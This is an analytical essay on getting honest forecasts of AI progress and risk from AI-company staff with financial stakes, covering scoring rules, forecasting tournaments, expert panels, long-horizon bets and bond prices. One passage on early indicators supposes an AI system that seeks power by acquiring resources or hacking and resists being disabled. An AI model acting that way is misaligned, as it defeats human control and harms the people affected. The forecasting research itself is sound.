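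There is some evidence that the scores can work without being explained. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 27 people received truth serum payments after each answer, with no explanation and no request to be honest. They claimed to recognize fewer made-up items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they claimed significantly fewer than people who had received flat payments in an earlier experiment. But they had 60 quick questions to learn from, while an engineer may have to make a single forecast about the automation of AI research.

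Lehmann's review also covers three papers from 2025. In one, Aurélien Baillon, Cem Peker and Sophie van der Zee fully explained the payments to participants and didn't hint that honesty was best. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could do an unpaid chore to get more evidence. They did the most chores when paid for being right, fewer when paid based on other participants' answers, and fewest when paid a flat fee. In a second experiment, payments based on others' answers increased admissions of breaking infection-control rules by 10%, although participants said they understood the task less well. A very similar method had no effect on honesty in another trial by Baillon and other colleagues.

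The third paper is more relevant to the regulator's interest in rare disasters. In it, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that people's estimates of unlikely events were more accurate when they were scored against a combination of other forecasts than when they were simply asked. Scoring them against actual outcomes improved accuracy by about as much.

Researchers disagree about how much of the scoring to explain to participants. Weaver and Prelec think the details may confuse people or encourage them to game the scoring. Lehmann warns that an unexplained promise that honesty pays may be untrue, and that people who find out may stop trusting researchers. AI company engineers could look up the formula and see that a shared financial stake can stop it from rewarding honesty.

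A regulator that wants to try peer scoring should therefore explain the payments and check that the engineers understand them. It should also simply ask a comparison group of engineers for their forecasts, using questions that will resolve soon. Lehmann finds that simply asking usually works fairly well, so a complicated payment is worthwhile only if it does better.

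## What have forecasting tournaments shown about AI experts?

A regulator that wants forecasts from many people can run a tournament, in which everyone answers the same questions and the organisers rank participants as the outcomes become known. Tournaments usually pay little and rely on participants' desire to outperform each other. Much of the evidence on how AI experts' forecasts compare with those of outsiders comes from tournaments.

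### Rank, reputation and prizes

The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference. Other contests offer one large prize, such as the $1 million Netflix promised to the team whose software best predicted how users would rate films. Recruiters also hire people who do well in machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer.

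Most prizes are much smaller than Netflix's. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which the makers of forecasting programs competed for a total of $50,000. The average Anthropic employee gains or loses that much when the company's share price moves by about 0.11%. Winning a title might motivate this employee more than the money, but she would have to forecast under her own name to build a public reputation, and her employer could then see that she had taken part.

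### Why a first prize rewards exaggeration

Suppose two people forecast a single event, and the one with the better score wins the only prize. One of them believes the chance is 80% and expects her rival to report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. She can therefore quadruple her chance of winning by giving a forecast she doesn't believe. Her rival can reason the same way, and both may end up reporting close to 100%.

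A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because she now cares only about having the best score. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest on US college basketball, used similar reasoning. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under some assumptions, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts, because simple averages tend to be too cautious. But more advanced ways of combining forecasts correct for that caution and can make better use of honest answers.

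Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give every forecaster a strict reason to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores earn better odds. With quadratic scores that run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, each forecaster's chance of winning can be

(1 + her score − average score of the others) / number of forecasters.

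These chances always add up to 100%. She can't change the others' scores, so she does best by maximising her own expected score, which means reporting what she believes. In the example above:

1. If she reports 80% and the event happens, she scores 0.96 and her rival scores 0.99. Her chance of winning is (1 + 0.96 − 0.99)/2 = 48.5%.
2. If the event doesn't happen, she scores 0.36 and her rival scores 0.19, so her chance is 58.5%.
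3. Given her belief of 80%, her overall chance is 0.8 × 48.5% + 0.2 × 58.5% = 50.5%.
4. If she reports 95% instead, her overall chance falls to 49.4%.

However, a poor forecaster is almost as likely to win as an excellent one. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But honest forecasting is the best strategy in this version only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the others. That is rarely true of questions about AI, because a single new model can affect many of them.

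A lottery also can't outweigh a forecaster's large stake in the decision. In the earlier cyberattack example, the engineer saves $200,000 by reporting just under 20% when she believes 30%. In a lottery among 100 forecasters for a $50,000 prize, that misreport would cost her $5 on average. The prize would have to be $2 billion to deter her.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team could read another team's forecasts and arguments.

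Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. For questions that wouldn't resolve for decades, the organisers used a form of reciprocal scoring.

The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much, even though both had a financial incentive to be persuasive. The gap can't simply be due to one side not having heard the other's arguments. The organisers later suggested that people had looked for evidence that supported their existing views because a wrong forecast about 2100 was unlikely to embarrass them.

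Estimates of such small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to results AI systems later achieved.

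| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI progressed faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. If each figure were a single yes-or-no forecast under the quadratic score, with b at $1,000, the superforecasters would have lost an average of $819 per question and the experts $584, compared with $250 for someone who wrote 50% every time.

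The superforecasters had excellent records and no obvious financial reason to play down AI, but they still underestimated it, so having no stake doesn't make a forecaster accurate. This is a problem for reciprocal scoring, which would have rewarded the experts for copying the superforecasters. On average, the experts gave these four outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. In the earlier calculation, with α at 1 and π at 9, an honest expert who believed 24.6% would have reported about 11%.

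Specialists aren't necessarily better forecasters in general. On climate technology, both the experts and the superforecasters were too optimistic, and the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

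In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI specialists may have known something that the superforecasters didn't, or they may have been too optimistic about their own field and turned out to be right because progress happened to speed up. Four questions about the same few years of progress are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

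Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at the 3rd percentile among tournament participants. But individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions involved slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favoured those rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth, but the median forecasts still didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

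### Does a good record identify whom to trust on extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so selecting participants by their short-term records would not have consistently raised or lowered a regulator's estimates of those risks.

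Participants who were very worried about AI tended to overestimate how worried the others were. But this isn't good evidence that their own risk estimates were too high, because low estimates were common in the tournament. Someone with a low estimate could predict the others fairly well just by assuming they agreed with her.

The tournament also can't show whether financial interests affected anyone's forecasts. It compared specialists with generalists, not shareholders with people who owned no shares.

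### A monthly panel of AI experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project that the institute began in June 2025, a monthly survey planned to run for at least three years. The institute invited highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, researchers at think tanks and technical staff at AI companies. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

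The experts included 76 people from industry, but only 20 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Many of the others worked for smaller developers or for companies that use AI in their products.

An expert who completes all 12 surveys in a year earns $2,000. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, so the pay is about $227 an hour. That is reasonable for most experts, but $2,000 is less than 0.005% of the average Anthropic employee's holding. Superforecasters earn half as much per survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each.

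The researchers also offer prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. They score the forecasts with proper scoring rules, but acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers can encourage people to exaggerate. If there is no reliable data when a question is due to resolve, they plan to ask the panel for its best estimate. Panellists with shares in AI companies could then help settle questions that affect those companies.

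### Do industry staff make different forecasts?

Murphy and colleagues compared the four types of expert in pairs, using 68 forecasts about the pace of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. They concluded that the groups expect broadly similar futures and questioned the popular belief that AI company employees are unusually optimistic.

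This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could easily have missed a moderate bias. Half of the 408 comparisons didn't involve industry staff. As a rough guide, a test with 76 people in each group will usually detect a difference only if a random industry member gives a higher forecast than a random academic at least 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. With only the 20 people from the five leading companies, the threshold would have been about 70%.

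The panel also wasn't designed to study financial interests. Murphy and colleagues describe collecting information on age, education, experience and employer, and they checked for funding ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they will do the most good. But they don't mention asking about shares or stock options, and they report no analysis of them.

Employment is a poor substitute for that information. The researchers classified people by their current main job, so an engineer who left OpenAI for a think tank would count as a policy expert even if she had kept her shares. A professor who advises an AI company would count as a computer scientist or an economist.

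Most panellists expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. In January 2025, for example, Dario Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. If the industry staff on the panel are typical, working at an AI company isn't enough to explain the leaders' optimism. But leaders usually own much more stock than their staff, have to persuade investors, and see more of their companies' results.

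Some panellists discounted company claims because of the companies' vested interests. The second survey asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous maths problems of which only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance by the end of 2030. Panellists with high forecasts often cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. A sceptic dismissed "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". The sceptic had good reason to doubt the company's motives, but those motives were weak evidence about how fast AI would progress.

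### What the panel expected in 2026

Like the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, the panel's experts underestimated AI. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a set of difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The question will therefore resolve at 33% or more.

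The next table gives median forecasts from two Forecasting Research Institute surveys in spring 2026. The first three rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the last comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task that AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, in hours of expert work | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
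| Year when AI will complete 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

AI progress soon caught up with the first forecast. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. When the survey opened on April 20, the record at that success rate was 1.5 hours.

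In 2022, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did, and this was usually still true where the groups disagreed in the panel's first surveys. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to manage 8-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts had. New evidence can explain this shift without any change in the forecasters' financial holdings, which suggests that at least part of the earlier gap came from how the two groups interpreted the evidence.

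Forecasts of catastrophe depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Industry staff have the most relevant knowledge about that speed, but the institute's summaries of the 2026 surveys combine their forecasts with those of the other experts.

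The Forecasting Research Institute could learn more from its surveys by separating the answers of industry staff from those of academics. It asked experts about AI's dangers in May and June, and about AI's benefits in June and July. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the later survey, in which the median expert expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in rich countries to 5% a year by 2050. AI company employees who wanted to discourage regulation would have a reason to understate the dangers and overstate the benefits. If industry staff forecast less danger and more benefit than academics who expected equally fast progress, that would be more suspicious than a gap on either survey alone, though it could still reflect sincere optimism about their companies' work.

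Superforecasters can have stakes too. Another survey asked them when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary left out important nuance and that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views. The company may be right, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. A regulator who wants a disinterested panel therefore has to check for conflicts of interest on each question.

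### How a predicted vote became a probability

The average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid", over "slow" or "moderate", as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI would match or surpass the best humans in most fields. This was the panel's most quoted result in 2025, but it was quoted as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which the experts were not asked to estimate.

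The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the difference matters. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

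Suppose an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance is asked what percentage of panellists will choose "rapid". She expects 90% to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Under the panel's squared-error scoring, her best answer is the probability-weighted average, 36%. If the panel scored answers by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely result. Readers therefore can't interpret an answer of 23% as a 23% belief in rapid progress without knowing how she expects the other panellists to answer.

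Many respondents probably didn't do this calculation. The scenarios filled more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid", and also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project.

The researchers had chosen the question because they could score it. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The researchers also argued that the panel's collective judgement was more trustworthy than any one member's. titotal agreed that scorable questions are useful, but suggested asking experts first for their own probability and then for a prediction of the panel's answer. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and the report's main findings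 didn't depend on that question alone.

### Who declines to take part

Industry experts were much less likely than other experts to join the panel. The table uses the categories the researchers originally assigned to people on their recruitment lists.

| Type of expert | People on the lists | People who took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
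| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Employees of the leading AI developers made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for over- and underrepresented groups, which barely changed the overall results.

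Weighting can't replace the views of people who don't join the panel. If the employees with the most stock or the most alarming information were the least likely to join, giving their colleagues' answers more weight wouldn't correct the forecast. Some panellists also skip questions because they have inside information. They may be acting properly, but the panel loses their forecasts on the subjects they know best.

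Experts may also drop out partway through. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts did, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in forecasting or unusually worried about the risks.

If industry staff gave higher forecasts than academics, that therefore wouldn't prove bias, since the difference could also reflect inside knowledge or self-selection. Similar forecasts wouldn't rule out bias either. Inside knowledge might lead an engineer to raise her forecast by 10 points, and fear of regulation might lead her to lower it by 10. She would then agree with an academic who had neither the knowledge nor the fear.

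The panel's organizers survey the same people repeatedly. If they also asked members, in broad bands, how much of their wealth depends on AI companies, they could compare changes in members' forecasts with changes in their holdings. Some members would refuse to answer, perhaps especially those with the largest holdings.

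## How can forecasts that reach decades ahead be rewarded?

Some of the questions in the 2022 tournament won't resolve until 2100. It is hard for a regulator to pay for accuracy on such questions because the payment arrives late, the event is usually unlikely, and if the event is human extinction, nobody will be alive to receive the payment. Most proposed solutions replace the distant outcome with something the regulator can observe sooner.

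### Delay, rarity and extinction

At an interest rate of 5% a year, a payment due in 25 years is worth about 30% of its face value today. The regulator can offset this by multiplying the payment by 3.4, at no extra cost if it invests the money in the meantime. But the engineer has to trust that a public body will still exist and honour the promise. If she discounts the future at 10% a year, the payment is worth only 9% of its face value.

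The weak incentive to forecast rare events accurately is harder to offset. Suppose the engineer believes a disaster has a 3% chance of happening but reports 1%. Under the quadratic score with b at $10,000, this understatement costs her an average of 10,000 × 0.02² = $4. The logarithmic score penalises it more, but delay shrinks both penalties.

| When the regulator settles up | Cost of the lie today, quadratic score | Cost of the lie today, logarithmic score |
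|---|---|---|
| At once | $4.00 | $132 |
| In 25 years | $1.18 | $39 |
| In 2100 | $0.11 | $4 |

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for very unlikely events. They reject penalizing underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, even though underestimates could do more harm, because forecasters would then have a reason to report higher probabilities than they believe. They would rather collect honest forecasts and let policymakers add caution afterwards.

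The engineer can profit from her shares much sooner than from any of these scores. If a reassuring forecast about 2050 raises the share price this month, she can sell at the higher price decades before anyone learns whether the forecast was right.

Extinction reverses the incentive altogether:

1. Under the quadratic score, the engineer's expected charge is b[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²], where p is her belief and r is her report.
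2. If nobody can settle up after the event, the first term disappears and leaves b(1 − p)r².
3. This charge rises with r, so she does best by reporting zero.

An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 60% therefore reports zero, as does one who puts it at 1%. Other proper scoring rules have the same flaw. In terms of the convex curve g described earlier, an engineer who reports r is paid g(r) − rg′(r) if the event doesn't happen. The slope of that payment is −rg″(r), which is never positive because the curve bends upwards, so she never earns more by reporting a higher probability. Larger payments only strengthen her reason to report zero.

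Lesser catastrophes cause a milder version of the problem. If the engineer thinks there is a chance c that the regulator could still settle up after the event, her best report is

cp / (cp + 1 − p).

Suppose an expert believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill at least a billion people, and a 50% chance (c) that the payment system would survive such a disaster. She then reports about 5.3%. The regulator could correct for this by doubling every payment due after a disaster, but it would have to know c, and no multiple works when c is zero.

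### Paying on early indicators

One option is to pay for forecasts of nearer events whose outcomes should change people's minds about the distant one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock arrange such events in a conditional tree, in which each answer leads to a different forecast for the next question. The table shows a hypothetical example from their work.

| Does AI score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030? | Does the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045? | Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 |
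|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | Yes (45%) | 20% |
| Yes (50%) | No (55%) | 8% |
| No (50%) | Yes (10%) | 5% |
| No (50%) | No (90%) | 1% |

Weighting the branches by their probabilities gives an overall risk of 7.4%. A "yes" in 2030 would raise it to 13.4%, and a "no" would lower it to 1.4%, so the first question is worth asking. If the first question were whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, the later forecasts would be the same either way. Karger and colleagues measure the difference with an evidence ratio, which is roughly

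gap between the average forecasts on the two branches / typical disagreement within a branch.

A good indicator therefore moves the forecasters apart from their old view and brings them closer to each other.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists and 3 superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own extinction forecast. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

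Even so, no single question was very informative. Each score is a percentage of the most a forecaster could learn from a question. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, scored 6.3%, while the best of the popular questions scored 0.3%. These scores come from eight people's predictions of how they would change their own minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once the questions start to resolve in 2030, whether the forecasters update as they expected.

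Paying on indicators solves only part of the regulator's problem. The regulator can score the engineer's 50% forecast for 2030, but it can't score her claim about what a "yes" would mean for 2070. Suppose her honest beliefs match the table and she wants to avoid regulation. She can report the 2030 forecast truthfully but say that a "yes" would put the risk of catastrophe at 4% instead of 13.4%. This lowers her overall forecast from 7.4% to 2.7% without changing her accuracy payment.

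Her employer may also control the indicator. One of McCaslin and colleagues' more informative questions resolves "yes" if developers have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI system that has sought power, for example by acquiring resources or hacking. A company could make the answer "no" by hiding the incident or leaving the system running. Another question concerns revenue from deep learning, the technology behind current AI models, and companies can influence this revenue through their pricing and accounting. A third question is whether AI systems will cause serious restrictions on people's lives by 2030, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Outsiders could check this more easily, but it would give a warning only after considerable harm.

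Indicators also go out of date. AI models have improved so quickly at software tasks that performance on short programming problems could now hardly distinguish a dangerous future from a harmless one.

### Paying on a later forecast

The regulator could instead ask the same question again in a few years and treat the new forecast, F, as the outcome. Self-resolving markets use a similar idea over a much shorter time. The engineer then pays b(r − F)², so her best report is the average value she expects F to take. As in those markets, that average equals her own belief if the later panel is honest and knows everything she knows now.

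This method rewards inside knowledge only if it becomes public before the next panel meets. Suppose the engineer has seen test results that lead her to put the risk at 10%, while outsiders put it at 4%. If she thinks there is an even chance that the results will come out by then, she expects the panel's forecast to average 7%, so she reports 7%, halfway between the outsiders' forecast and her own. If she expects the company to keep the results secret for good, she does best by reporting 4%.

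A biased later panel also affects everyone who answers before it. Suppose the regulator asks about the same risk in 2026, 2028, 2030 and 2032, and pays each panel according to the next panel's answer. Everyone believes the risk is 10%, but AI company shareholders dominate the 2032 panel and report 4% to discourage regulation. Even if the first three panels own no AI shares, the 2030 panel foresees this and reports 4%, so the 2028 panel does too, and so does the engineer in 2026.

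Caring about the truth weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the first three panels give the next panel's answer nine times as much weight as their own belief, as in the earlier example of agreement payments, they report 5.6%, 5.1% and 4.6%. The regulator can limit the damage by choosing a final panel with no stake, giving it access to the company's evidence and excluding anyone whose earlier forecast will be scored against the panel's answer. Promising all this several years ahead is difficult, because the engineer's answer today depends on whom she expects a future regulator to appoint.

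### Bets in which the sceptic pays first

People can bet on the end of the world if the person who doubts it pays in advance. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humans are still living on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a similar, later bet, in which Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 and would get back $500 if he won.

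The bet is also a loan, though its terms look like even odds. Doubling $100 in 13 years requires a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan regards the bet mainly as one on real interest rates staying below that level. Yudkowsky's acceptance implies different beliefs depending on how he values money over time. If he values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar now, he gains only if he puts the chance of doom above 50%. That threshold falls to 35% if he discounts the future by 2% a year, and to zero if he discounts it by 5.5%.

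An ordinary loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% above inflation would therefore do better to do that, however likely he thinks doom is. Someone who accepts Caplan's terms anyway may be short of credit, or may want to show publicly that he means what he says.

The regulator could turn the prepaid bet into a proper scoring rule. Leaving interest aside, it would pay the engineer b(2r − r²) now, and she would repay 2br if humanity survived. Her expected gain is

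b(2r − r²) − (1 − p)2br = b(2pr − r²),

which is highest when r = p. With b at $10,000, reporting 3% brings her $591 now and a debt of $600, while reporting 1% brings $199 and a debt of $200. If she believes 3%, honesty earns her $9 on average and the lower report earns $5.

This solves the extinction problem in theory, but the advantage of honesty is again only $4, and a small error in the interest rate can outweigh it. Suppose the debt runs for 25 years and the regulator charges 5% a year, while the engineer discounts the future at 6%. The loan is then attractive in itself, and she does best by reporting 23% to get a bigger one. Her shares can also give her a reason to exaggerate the danger. If she expects them to make her rich in most futures that humanity survives, the repayment matters little to her.

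The need for trust also limits these bets. Caplan has to rely on the pessimist to pay years later, and asking the pessimist to lock away $200 as security would defeat the purpose of giving him $100 to spend.

Bets on economic growth avoid the extinction problem, at least for the sceptics. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The first three win if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. The odds imply a 20% chance of this. But winnings are worth less to people who are getting much richer anyway, so the bet may appeal only to someone who puts the chance well above 20%. The five have locked up no money and rely on each other's reputations.

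Longer bets give weaker incentives. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on dramatic economic change that runs to the end of 2044. Discounted at 5% a year, that prize is worth about $2,100 in 2026. The terms also make Caplan the judge of whether he has lost. The website Long Bets hosts public long-term wagers, but Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that winnings must go to charity, so an engineer could gain a reputation or support a cause there but couldn't make money.

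### What interest rates can show

Investors already trade government bonds that mature in 30 years, and a forecast of advanced AI may be hidden in the prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people save less if they expect to be much richer later, and also if they expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest. In a simple version of the theory,

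real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + γ × growth,

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 2, growth at 1% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. It rises to 4% if people expect half a percentage point more growth each year, or if they see a 1% annual chance of extinction.

In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong. But low rates could have other explanations, because rates also reflect ageing populations, government debt and much else. Greater uncertainty about the future can even lower rates, since worried people save more.

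Studying short periods around AI news should remove some of these other influences. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US bond yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

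Taken literally, the simple theory implies that an average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd effect of good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as gains from AI going to wealthy people who save most of them. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another, that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

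AI news did not explain the rise in longer-run rates either. Estimates of the underlying US real rate have climbed by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four estimates in the days around AI releases and found total declines of 0.23 to 0.35 points. The simple theory predicts that the estimates would have risen if investors had been raising their forecasts of growth or extinction with each release.

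A regulator couldn't work out the chance of extinction from bond prices even if the theory were right. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that "doom" and "bliss" (an end to scarcity) have the same effect on prices, because money stops mattering in both.

Bond prices are harder for insiders to distort than a panel's forecasts, because the bond market is so large that an engineer could hardly move it to protect her shares. An insider who expects rates to rise can also profit as soon as other investors come to agree with her, without waiting for the event. But her trades are too small for prices to reflect much of what she knows, and she earns nothing if other investors don't come to agree with her before a catastrophe.

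### How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Old forecasts offer little evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts are. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that most were too vague to score, gave no probabilities or came with no simple forecast for comparison. A 1964 prediction that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available by 2000 could mean one universal vaccine or several common ones, so it is much harder to check than a 1980 prediction that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since the organisers of even the best-known exercises apparently never checked the results.

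The best test so far comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of specialists and educated generalists to forecast, up to 25 years ahead, which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers in 2022.

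| Subject | Specialists' average squared error | Others' average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than generalists, and better than a rule that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. They did not do so simply by raising more alarms, since when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. On borders, specialist knowledge gave no advantage, and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

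This is evidence of foresight over 25 years, but the test was narrow and favourable. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. Respondents had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. They also answered anonymously, and nothing in the study suggests they stood to gain from a particular answer. AI has changed far faster than the list of nuclear powers, and the people who know AI best often have a financial stake in it.

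### Does a good short-term record carry over?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on much nearer and less extreme questions. According to Open Philanthropy, most questions in the Good Judgment Project covered one to six months. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers write in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They expect the benefit of forecasting skill to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk.

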